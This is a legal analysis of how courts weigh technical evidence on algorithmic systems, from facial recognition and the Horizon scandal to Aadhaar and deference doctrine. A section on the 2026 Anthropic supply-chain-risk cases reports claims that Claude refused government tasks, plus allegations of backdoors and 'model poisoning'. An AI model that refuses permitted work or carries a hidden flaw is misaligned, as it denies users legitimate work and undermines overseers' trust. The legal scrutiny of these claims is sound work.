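This route suits a claimant with no access to the system. Bridges won the point without the training data, the code or any test results. Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, who work on public law, argue in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (2020) that the ruling requires government to do the testing wherever there is a credible risk of discrimination. They also think this is stricter than the usual rule, which lets a public body decide how far to investigate as long as its choice is not irrational.

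The judges made no finding about whether NeoFace was biased, and both sides overlooked this in their comments. The chief constable, Matt Jukes, was pleased that the court had acknowledged there was no evidence of bias, the Law Gazette reported, while a solicitor at Liberty, the organisation that backed Bridges, said that facial recognition discriminates against people of colour. The judgment supports Jukes only in that nobody had collected any evidence, and it gives Liberty a reason to worry but no proof of discrimination.

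The duty also stops helping claimants once the deployer has a respectable test to point to, as the London police had by the time Thompson and Carlo sued. A claimant then has to attack the test, and the court is again left with disagreeing experts. NEC, as a private supplier, did not owe Bridges this duty. Maxwell and Tomlinson also point out that Jain could cite a known problem with face recognition, but that it is unclear how much a public body must investigate when software is so new that nobody has yet found fault with anything like it.

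Canada's Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way two years earlier. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) prisoner, objected to the psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess his psychopathy and risk of reoffending. A high score can lead to segregation and reduce the chance of parole. Researchers had developed and validated the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. According to the expert evidence, tests of this kind are susceptible to cultural bias, but no one had tested whether these ones were biased.

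Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal had required proof that the service's assessment tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court required only some reason to doubt the tools, and found it in long-standing and credible concerns about cultural bias. It declared, by seven votes to two, that the service had breached its duty by not doing research that was well within its means. The court did not find the tools inaccurate, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

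Ewert's case also shows how long an institution can postpone such research. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the service closed his complaint in 2005 and promised to review the tools. In 2007 two courts relied on that review in dismissing an earlier case of his, but it later emerged that the service had never finished it. The appeal judges in *Bridges* were wise to give little credit for a review still in progress.

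### When the judge has to choose

In some cases, a court cannot avoid weighing the expert evidence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Post Office and other prosecutors secured convictions against more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, between 1999 and 2015. The convictions, for theft, fraud and false accounting, were based on figures from a computer system called Horizon. Other subpostmasters repaid money that Horizon showed as missing. When 555 subpostmasters sued, the court had to decide whether the software could have reported shortfalls that did not exist, and it could not settle that by asking who should have checked.

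The parties agreed a list of 15 questions, and Mr Justice Fraser began hearing them in March 2019. The Post Office unsuccessfully asked him to step down partway through. His ruling, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), has more than 900 paragraphs and a separate technical appendix. Jason Coyne, the claimants' computing expert, and Robert Worden, the Post Office's, narrowed the dispute a good deal in written reports and joint statements before either gave evidence.

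| Question | Coyne, for the subpostmasters | Worden, for the Post Office | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did bugs cause false shortfalls? | Yes, with 29 suspected bugs to examine | Some did, but too rarely to explain most of the losses claimed | Yes, on numerous occasions |
| Was Horizon robust? | Less than the Post Office claimed, especially in its early years | Yes, because its checks caught most errors | Not at first; doubtful from 2010; relatively robust from 2017 |
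| Could Fujitsu, which built it, change branch records remotely? | Yes, without the subpostmaster knowing | Yes, but it was rare and unlikely to matter | Yes, and it had done so |

The experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had left lasting errors in branch accounts. One occurred in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, when a subpostmistress tried to record £8,000 in cash on a frozen screen. Horizon entered the sum four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short.

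The experts also agreed that Horizon was "relatively robust" compared with other systems, and the Post Office emphasized this. In its opening submissions, which the Post Office Inquiry has published, it pressed the experts to address how likely the bugs were and how far their effects extended. Based on his statistics, Worden thought errors from bugs were so rare across millions of monthly branch accounts that they could account for only a small part of the claimants' losses.

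That argument has the same flaw as giving somebody the police have already stopped the rate of false face matches per person scanned. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bug falsifies one monthly account in 10,000. A network of 12,000 branches produces about 2.2 million monthly accounts in 15 years, so around 216 of them would falsely show money missing. Because the claimants were people whose accounts had gone wrong, falsified accounts were far more common among them than across the network.

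The judge seems to have given the most weight to Fujitsu's records. Fujitsu kept tickets for individual incidents and a log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. Coyne had worked through these records, and in some of them support staff identified a fault in the software. The court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years in which branches experienced them. A judge with no training in computing can read a dated ticket that describes a bug.

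Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team in the early 2000s, said that staff there could alter branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. A Fujitsu manager contradicted Roll in a first statement but conceded important points in a later one. Worden had relied on Fujitsu's account of its own system, so his opinion lost some of its support when that account changed.

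Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence and compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The Post Office's lawyers conceded in an internal paper, the *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), that it had lost "on virtually every point" apart from the current version of the system. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that parties should put forward a realistic case with careful expert evidence. The record supports their conclusion, although they were on the winning side.

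The case differs from *Bridges* mostly in the evidence the experts had. Coyne had years of Fujitsu's fault records, because parties to an ordinary civil claim must disclose relevant documents, while Jain had nothing from NEC. If Jain and Roberts had been cross-examined for a month, the judge would have learned which of them was the better witness but little about NeoFace.

### The presumption that computers work

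The convicted subpostmasters had much less evidence when they faced criminal courts. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless the party who doubts it produces evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed it because it had become burdensome as computers spread. A subpostmaster could say that the figures were wrong, but Fujitsu held the error logs that might have supported her.

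Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024. The presumption has survived so far. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice sought views on changing it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to abolish it. Under her amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. They could admit other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, read out the minister's own comparison with France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in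 both countries still functioned.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that she would deal with the problem through court rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, but worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. This concern is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now includes phone records or card payments. But the draft rules concern compliance with two existing sections on hearsay, which deal largely with information that people have supplied to a computer, so they may do little about faults in the software itself. The amendment rules made that June did not change the part of the criminal rules on hearsay. Arbuthnot also asked about civil cases, which the criminal rules do not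 cover.

### Aadhaar and the operator's numbers

India's Supreme Court faced a dispute over error rates on a far larger scale. Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph, and by 2018 it covered about 1.2 billion people. Many had to pass a fingerprint check to collect subsidised food. Opponents argued that the checks failed too often and that the people they failed were the poorest, including manual labourers with worn fingertips. In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, decided in September 2018, four of the five judges upheld most of the scheme.

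| Failure rate | Who supplied it | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.232% | The authority that runs Aadhaar | People whom the system cannot recognise |
| 12% | The authority's chief executive, speaking to the judges in March 2018 | Checks for government services that failed |
| 5% to 49% | The finance ministry's *Economic Survey 2016–17* | Failed checks in four places, with Jharkhand the worst and Rajasthan at 37% |

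The petitioners multiplied the lowest figure by the number of people enrolled and estimated that nearly 2.8 million people were at risk of exclusion. The majority reasoned from the same figure that if the system worked for 99.76% of people, scrapping it would hurt them for the sake of a tiny minority whose problems officials could fix. They also relied on the government's assurance that nobody would lose benefits because a check had failed.

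Ending compulsory fingerprint checks would not have cut off everyone for whom the checks worked, because people collected rations before Aadhaar, though often through a corrupt system. The majority of the judges also accepted the Aadhaar authority's accuracy figure, although no independent body had tested it and the authority's own chief executive had reported a failure rate about fifty times higher for government services. Both rates could be true, since someone who fails with one finger may succeed with another. But neither measures how many households went home without food, which is what the judges needed to know.

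Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, cited the *Economic Survey* figures and concluded that no failure rate is acceptable when the benefit is food. That standard is hard for any system to meet, including the paper ration cards that Aadhaar replaced. But he at least looked for numbers that the operator had not produced.

### Signs of a poor resolution

The clearest sign that a court has resolved a technical dispute badly is that its decision depends on a figure from the deployer that nobody else has tested. The petitioners in Aadhaar share some of the blame, because they built their own argument on the authority's rate, which made it easy for the judges to treat that rate as agreed.

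How the judge treated missing evidence also matters. A lack of proof is informative if somebody has looked for it, as the laboratory did when it ran the London police's software on known faces, but it means almost nothing if the only people able to look chose not to. The High Court in *Bridges* did not draw that distinction.

Agreement between experts can also mislead. Coyne and Worden agreed that Horizon was "relatively robust", and a hurried judge might have looked no further. The phrase compared Horizon with other large systems, but most of those systems do not produce records that are used to imprison their users.

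Finally, an expert may take his client's facts as given. Worden could be no more reliable on remote access than the Fujitsu staff who had described it to him. A judge who compared only the two experts' qualifications and manner would have missed this weakness, which came to light only because of a former support engineer.

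## Deciding how far to defer to the government's technical judgment

A court that defers to a public body accepts its technical judgment without deciding whether that judgment is right. India's judges did this with the Aadhaar authority's failure rate, but the appeal judges in *Bridges* would not do it for South Wales Police.

How far a court should defer depends on what the public body has decided. Suppose a transport agency approves driverless lorries. It must work out whether the law gives it power over them, predict how many crashes they will cause, and decide whether cheaper freight justifies that many crashes. Judges know more about the law than the agency does, but they know less about crashes and were not elected to make the trade-off. American judges now decide the legal question themselves, but they usually accept the agency's prediction and its trade-off if it has explained them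 sensibly.

### Nuclear waste, herring boats and a railway

In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of waste from nuclear power stations, although nobody had built a permanent store for it. The Commission assumed that the long-lived waste would be sealed in salt beds and never leak, and officials had to use that assumption when deciding whether to license a new power station. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that this kept the uncertainty out of licensing decisions, and a federal appeals court agreed.

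In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such a judgment must generally be "at its most deferential". She relied on how the Commission had handled its doubts, without holding that leakage would be zero. The Commission had discussed those doubts openly, used the zero-leakage assumption for a limited purpose, and overestimated other releases, for example by assuming that gases in the fuel would escape before the store was sealed.

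Deferring most to an agency's scientific predictions gives it the most freedom where it is most likely to be wrong. The usual reply is that somebody has to decide, and a judge would be wrong more often. That reply is much stronger when the agency has disclosed its uncertainty, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had. The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from power stations, so nobody has been able to check the Commission's prediction about how one would perform.

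For forty years American courts also deferred to agencies on the law itself. Under *Chevron* (1984), a judge who found a statute unclear had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. Congress can also expressly leave a choice to an agency, and courts must respect that.

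A year later the Court strengthened deference to agencies on facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), an appeals court had faulted a federal board that approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The board's environmental report ran to about 3,600 pages but did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told judges not to micromanage an agency's choices about what to examine if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He cited *Baltimore Gas* and extended its most deferential standard to agencies' speculative assessments as well as their scientific ones.

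Together these decisions give challengers a reason to present a dispute as a question of law and agencies a reason to present it as one of fact. Often it is both: whether software is a "risk" under a statute, for example, depends on what Congress meant by the word and on what the software is likely to do.

### A regulator that lost on power

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and runs, instead of buying a kit from a manufacturer. Many are genetic tests, including some for inherited cancer risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long claimed power over these tests but had mostly not regulated them. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in their regulation as medical devices over four years.

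As technical reasons for the rule, the FDA pointed to tests that had given patients wrong results and to design or validation problems it had found in 82 of 125 early laboratory applications for Covid tests. The laboratories replied that the rule would be expensive and would stop them from developing tests for rare conditions. To weigh these arguments, a court would have needed to know how often the tests were wrong and how many would disappear under the rule.

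In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA* (31 March 2025), Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the FDA's rule regulating laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, without needing to settle the technical questions. Applying *Loper Bright*, he asked what Congress had meant by a "device". The statutory definition lists things such as instruments, machines and implements, which he read as physical objects. He considered a laboratory test to be a service that professionals perform, and Congress had dealt with laboratories in a separate 1988 law. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

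A wrong result matters as much to a patient whether it came from a kit or from a laboratory's own method, so the legal line between the two does not follow the medical risk. Jordan would answer that Congress drew the line and can move it. But the ruling protects careless laboratories as much as excellent ones. A regulator that stretches an old statute to cover AI software risks a similar ruling, however good its test results are.

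### The state that goes first

European human rights judges use a different idea, the margin of appreciation: the room they leave national authorities to balance a right against a public interest. The margin varies with the right at stake and with how far European countries agree on the issue.

In 2001 police in Sheffield arrested an eleven-year-old boy, known as S, on suspicion of attempted robbery, and Michael Marper on suspicion of harassing his partner. A court acquitted S, and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. The police kept their fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles indefinitely, as English law allowed. Britain's highest court rejected their challenge in 2004, and they went to the European Court of Human Rights.

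According to the government's figures, the police had kept about 200,000 DNA profiles since May 2001 that the earlier law would have required them to destroy. Some 8,500 of these, or roughly one in 24, had matched DNA from crime scenes, in connection with about 14,000 offences, including 114 murders.

In *S and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights did not simply accept the government's DNA match figures as proof that police needed to keep the profiles of people whom no court had convicted. The figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many convictions had depended on keeping those profiles. Police could have made many of the matches anyway by taking a new sample when they arrested somebody for a later offence, and the figures did not show how many crimes they would have failed to solve under a narrower law. Even so, the court accepted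 that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime.

The government lost because the policy was "blanket and indiscriminate". It treated a murder suspect and a child accused of a minor theft alike, set no time limit on storage, and gave people like S little chance of having their data removed. England, Wales and Northern Ireland seemed to be the only places in the Council of Europe, which then had 47 member countries, that allowed unlimited storage on this scale.

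Britain had built the first and most developed national DNA database, and the government could have used this to explain why it was alone. The judges counted it against the government, writing that a state that claims a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". A good argument for this rule is that the first country to use a technology has the most information about it, and others may copy what it does. The opposing argument is that countries that have never tried a technology provide poor evidence of how useful it is, so the rule lets governments that are slow to adopt a technology set limits for those that adopt it early.

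*Baltimore Gas* and *Marper* decided different questions, which may help explain why the American judges deferred more because the science was new, while the European judges demanded more of the government because the technology was new. O'Connor was reviewing a prediction, whereas the Strasbourg judges largely accepted the government's claim about benefits and ruled on whether those benefits justified the intrusion. English judges can also give weight to police experience when they apply the same human rights law, as they did in the Thompson and Carlo case.

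### A memo about Claude

In 2026, two American courts had to sort out the law, the prediction and the choice in a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had given the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, a less restricted version than its commercial one, but the contract terms still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

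In autumn 2025 the Department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused to drop the last two restrictions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which shuts a supplier out of defence contracts.

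Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, using two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the action under one statute before a federal trial judge in California, and the action under the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The disputed technical judgment was the government's prediction of what Anthropic might do to its own model, so neither court had to decide whether Amodei was right about Claude's reliability.

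### The backdoor that disappeared

That prediction came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors (hidden ways for the maker to get in).

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business. They said that a Claude model does not change after installation. Once Anthropic has supplied it to the Department or a contractor, the company cannot access it, alter it, switch it off or see what users type. To change its behaviour, the company must train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone installs it.

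In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin traced how the government's position moved:

1. On 2 March Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic could interfere during operations.
2. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during one.
3. On 24 March he made a further statement in which he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions.
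4. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that live access was "not DoW's true concern", and that the threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic secretly builds a flaw into a future version.

Lin therefore did not have to choose between experts, because the government had no evidence against Anthropic's account and had stopped defending its own. On the remaining claim, about poisoning, she found that the Department tested each model with prompts like those it would use in practice and controlled when new versions were installed. The government offered no evidence that the tests would miss a planted flaw. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

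A judge reviewing an agency's decision normally looks only at the documents the agency had when it decided. That would have excluded Anthropic's evidence, a statement Ramasamy made during the lawsuit. Lin used the statement to understand the technology, which those documents didn't cover, and not to judge whether the decision was wise. She added that she would have reached the same result without it. The rule is meant to stop judges from remaking decisions with new facts, but it makes sense only if the other side had a chance to give its facts to the agency, and Anthropic didn't see the reasons for its designation until after it had sued.

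On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on every claim except the one that the President had exceeded his powers, though she cleared some agencies that had not acted or had taken only interim steps. The government had argued that her review had to be "most deferential", the *Baltimore Gas* standard, because predictions about supply chains were within its special expertise. She replied that "even according maximum deference" she could find no basis for suspecting covert sabotage.

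### The same label in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry on the lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court had similarly given great weight to the Navy's judgment about sonar training.

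On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude was a risk to national security. He relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way.

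The two courts reached opposite results largely because they were applying different statutes.

| | Statute in California | Statute in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a system |

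Lin read the California statute as covering covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement over a contract. Katsas held that "manipulate" needs no bad motive and can mean to operate or control something skilfully. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

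This reading changed which technical facts mattered. The government needed some reason to think that Anthropic would secretly damage its model to justify a fear of sabotage, and it had none. To justify a fear that Claude would refuse a task, it only had to show that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which the company says openly. A model can still refuse even if it has no backdoor and never changes after installation. The two courts could therefore have agreed on every engineering fact and still disagreed about the result.

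Under *Loper Bright*, neither court owed the government any deference on the meaning of these words. Katsas interpreted the text himself and deferred only on the assessment of national security. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, used the same methods and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who rely on deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a certain threat, not just a possible one, as soon as it is able and willing to enforce limits that the Department thinks unreasonable. Kevin Frazier makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Lawfare, 2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

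The majority's reasoning also does not explain why the Department was willing to keep Claude if Anthropic signed a promise to allow all lawful uses. If the danger lay in refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude, signing would not have removed them, because a contract does not change a model's weights. The best answer is probably that a supplier who accepted the term would also have agreed to train the refusals out.

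### The government's case

The government had a better argument than Michael's memo suggests. Nobody can read a large language model's weights and list what it will refuse to do. Testers find the refusals they think to look for, but a model trained on broad principles may apply them to a situation no tester imagined, and a commander might first discover the refusal during an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that this unpredictability, together with the Department's lack of trust in the company, might be enough to justify the label.

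The Department could not check every possible behaviour of the system, so it had to trust in part the intentions of its maker, Anthropic, which had named lawful uses it would not support. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin regarded this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer might reasonably worry that he could not risk stopping to make such a call during a battle. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that national security should not end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

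The government was also acting as a buyer rather than a regulator. No company has a right to sell it software, and voters cannot hold a judge accountable for forcing an army to keep a supplier during a war. Lin agreed that the Department could choose any supplier it liked, but objected that it had gone much further. Hegseth had also forbidden every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, even work unconnected with defence, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this.

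The Department replied that not buying Claude would not keep it out of other contractors' products. That is a real difficulty with software that companies build into other software. But Michael had not given this reason in his memo, and Lin noted that the ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors. The Department did not explain in its papers why those rules were inadequate.

### What earns deference

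The courts also drew different conclusions from facts they largely agreed on.

| Fact | Judge Lin, California | Judge Katsas, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Claude refused some government requests | Lin discussed one episode, at a health agency using the commercial version, which Anthropic worked promptly to fix | Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed government work |
| An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in an operation | Nobody at the company tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Department he had no objection | The Department could not be sure Claude would perform |
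| Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" online | Evidence that he was punishing its speech | Colourful language about a contract dispute |
| Negotiations continued after Amodei criticised the government in public | The Department wanted a deal and a public punishment as well | Public criticism was not the reason |
| Anthropic got no formal notice beforehand | Unlawful without proof of urgency | Prompt notice and a fair chance to reply afterwards were enough |

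Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without losing any government work, so its speech could not explain a sudden ban. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this passage. Lin reached the opposite result with the same kind of argument, reasoning that the two restrictions alone could not explain the ban because they had been in place for two years while the Department gave Anthropic security clearances and praise. Timing cannot settle the motive, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism. Lin relied partly on the burden of proof. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to show that it would have done the same without that speech.

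Courts have more reason to defer to a technical judgment that was recorded when it was made. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent years on its waste figures and published its doubts about them. Michael dated his memo three days after Hegseth announced the result, and nearly every document supporting the designation dates from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit. The exception, a supplier's background report from 26 February, contained no evidence of the risks. The Department's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was also negotiating the contract. Deference rests on expertise, so it matters who made the judgment, and a negotiator's view of the other side is weak evidence about its software. Michael defended his role by saying that his office had taken over AI assessments because it understood the subject.

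Courts allow an official to want a particular result before asking staff to study it. But Lin relied on a 2019 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Yuvraj Tuli had urged judges to take this approach before either court gave its final ruling, arguing in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (2026) that they must separate genuine security judgments from pretexts.

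In deciding how far to defer, a court can consider whether the government's conduct was consistent with its technical judgment. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel essential suppliers, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

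This conduct badly undermines the memo's claim of suspected sabotage, because a buyer would not sign a contract with a suspected saboteur. It does much less damage to the weaker claim that the seller's limits will cause trouble, since a buyer can have that fear, still want the product, and keep negotiating to remove the limits. How much inconsistent conduct counts against the government therefore depends on which fear it has put forward, and the Washington statute required only the milder one.

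Emergencies can excuse a thin record and a lack of warning, as when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. The statute in the Washington case expressly allows the government to delay notice for urgent national security reasons. But Hegseth gave the military up to six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic argued that he could not sensibly require the company to keep supplying a dangerous product while banning other contractors from using it. The government can reply that removing software in the middle of a war is also dangerous. That explains the six months, but not why the government could not have spent the first two weeks hearing Anthropic's answer.

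Five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin saw no principled difference between the cases, but the D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied with what the Pentagon had done for Anthropic after the fact.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. He based this on the full court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases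 since 2018.

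## Judging a system that is still on trial or keeps changing

Judge Lin could give weight to the Pentagon's tests of Claude because an installed model stays the same until someone replaces it. Other deployers change a system during the case, or stop using it before a judge can rule. The judge must then decide which version the case is about.

| Version | What speaks for judging it | What speaks against |
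|---|---|---|
| As the deployer used it | Records of its use exist, and deployers should answer for what they did | Nobody may run that version any more |
| As it is now | A court order can only affect what the deployer does from now on | The deployer can change it shortly before the hearing, and testers have had little time with it |
| As it is likely to become | The rule will outlast one product | Judges have to predict technology, and may ban something because of harm that never comes |

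Which version of a system a court should judge often depends on the remedy sought. A claimant who wants money, or a defendant who wants evidence kept out of a trial, is complaining about something that has already happened, so the version used at the time matters. A claimant who wants the deployer to stop needs to show what the deployer is doing now or will do next. The choice is harder for the US Supreme Court when it rules on police surveillance, because its rule also binds every other police force, whatever equipment they buy later.

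### Ruling on the next device

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence of a crime. Much of the argument about new technology is therefore over whether using it counts as a search.

In 1991 a federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Oregon. Growing it indoors requires hot lamps, so agents pointed a thermal imager at the house from a parked car for a few minutes. It showed that one wall and the roof over the garage were warmer than the rest of the house. The device could not show people or objects inside.

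In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that agents conducted a search when they used an imager to measure heat on the outside of a house. Justice Antonin Scalia conceded that the imager was "relatively crude", but wrote that the rule had to allow for "more sophisticated systems that are already in use or in development". His examples included Justice Department research on radar that could see through walls. The Court's rule covers any device that is not in general public use and reveals details of a home that police could once have learned only by going in. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, would have judged the imager the agents used and left future devices to legislators.

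Scalia's forecast was accurate. By 2014 a federal appeals court was considering a case in which officers had used a handheld radar that could detect breathing inside a house (*United States v. Denson*). But anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone, so police could argue that the technology is in "general public use" and that *Kyllo*'s protection has lapsed.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered phone company records of which masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The government argued that the records were less precise than GPS. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that prosecutors had thought them accurate enough to highlight in their closing argument. He also repeated Scalia's words about systems in development and noted that mast records were fast approaching the precision of GPS. Timothy Carpenter's records dated from the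 start of the decade, so a rule based on them would already have been out of date when the Court announced it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search.

### Two hours of location data

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had footage of him apparently talking on a phone but no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone that was in a given area at a given time. Google found 19 phones that had been within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Police narrowed these to nine, received two hours of location data for each, and then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

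The data came from Location History, a Google service that combined signals from Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, GPS and phone masts.

| | Kyllo | Carpenter | Chatrie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Relative heat of the outside of a house | A sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | About 20 metres, with an estimate of the floor |
| Coverage | One house, for a few minutes | About 101 points a day | A point every two minutes, or 720 a day |
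| Amount the police obtained | One scan | At least seven days | Two hours |

A circle with a radius of 20 metres has about 1/250 of the area of the smallest cell sector in *Carpenter*. In *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, Justice Elena Kagan relied on this precision to find Location History more revealing than phone-mast records. Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but reasoned that the data were Chatrie's property.

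The government's main argument was that two hours was too short to reveal much. Kagan answered that one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and that the police had chosen their two hours from a comprehensive database. The government also admitted that tracking someone into a home would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance what they will find, so whether they have conducted a search cannot depend on what they find. For the same reason, a judge assessing a surveillance tool should look at what it lets police learn, even if they learned little in a particular case.

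In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Kagan described the service as it worked in 2019 and addressed the change in a footnote. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the change made the case a poor one to take, since police could not repeat the procedure. He added that the evidence would almost certainly remain admissible anyway, because the officers had relied on a warrant in good faith.

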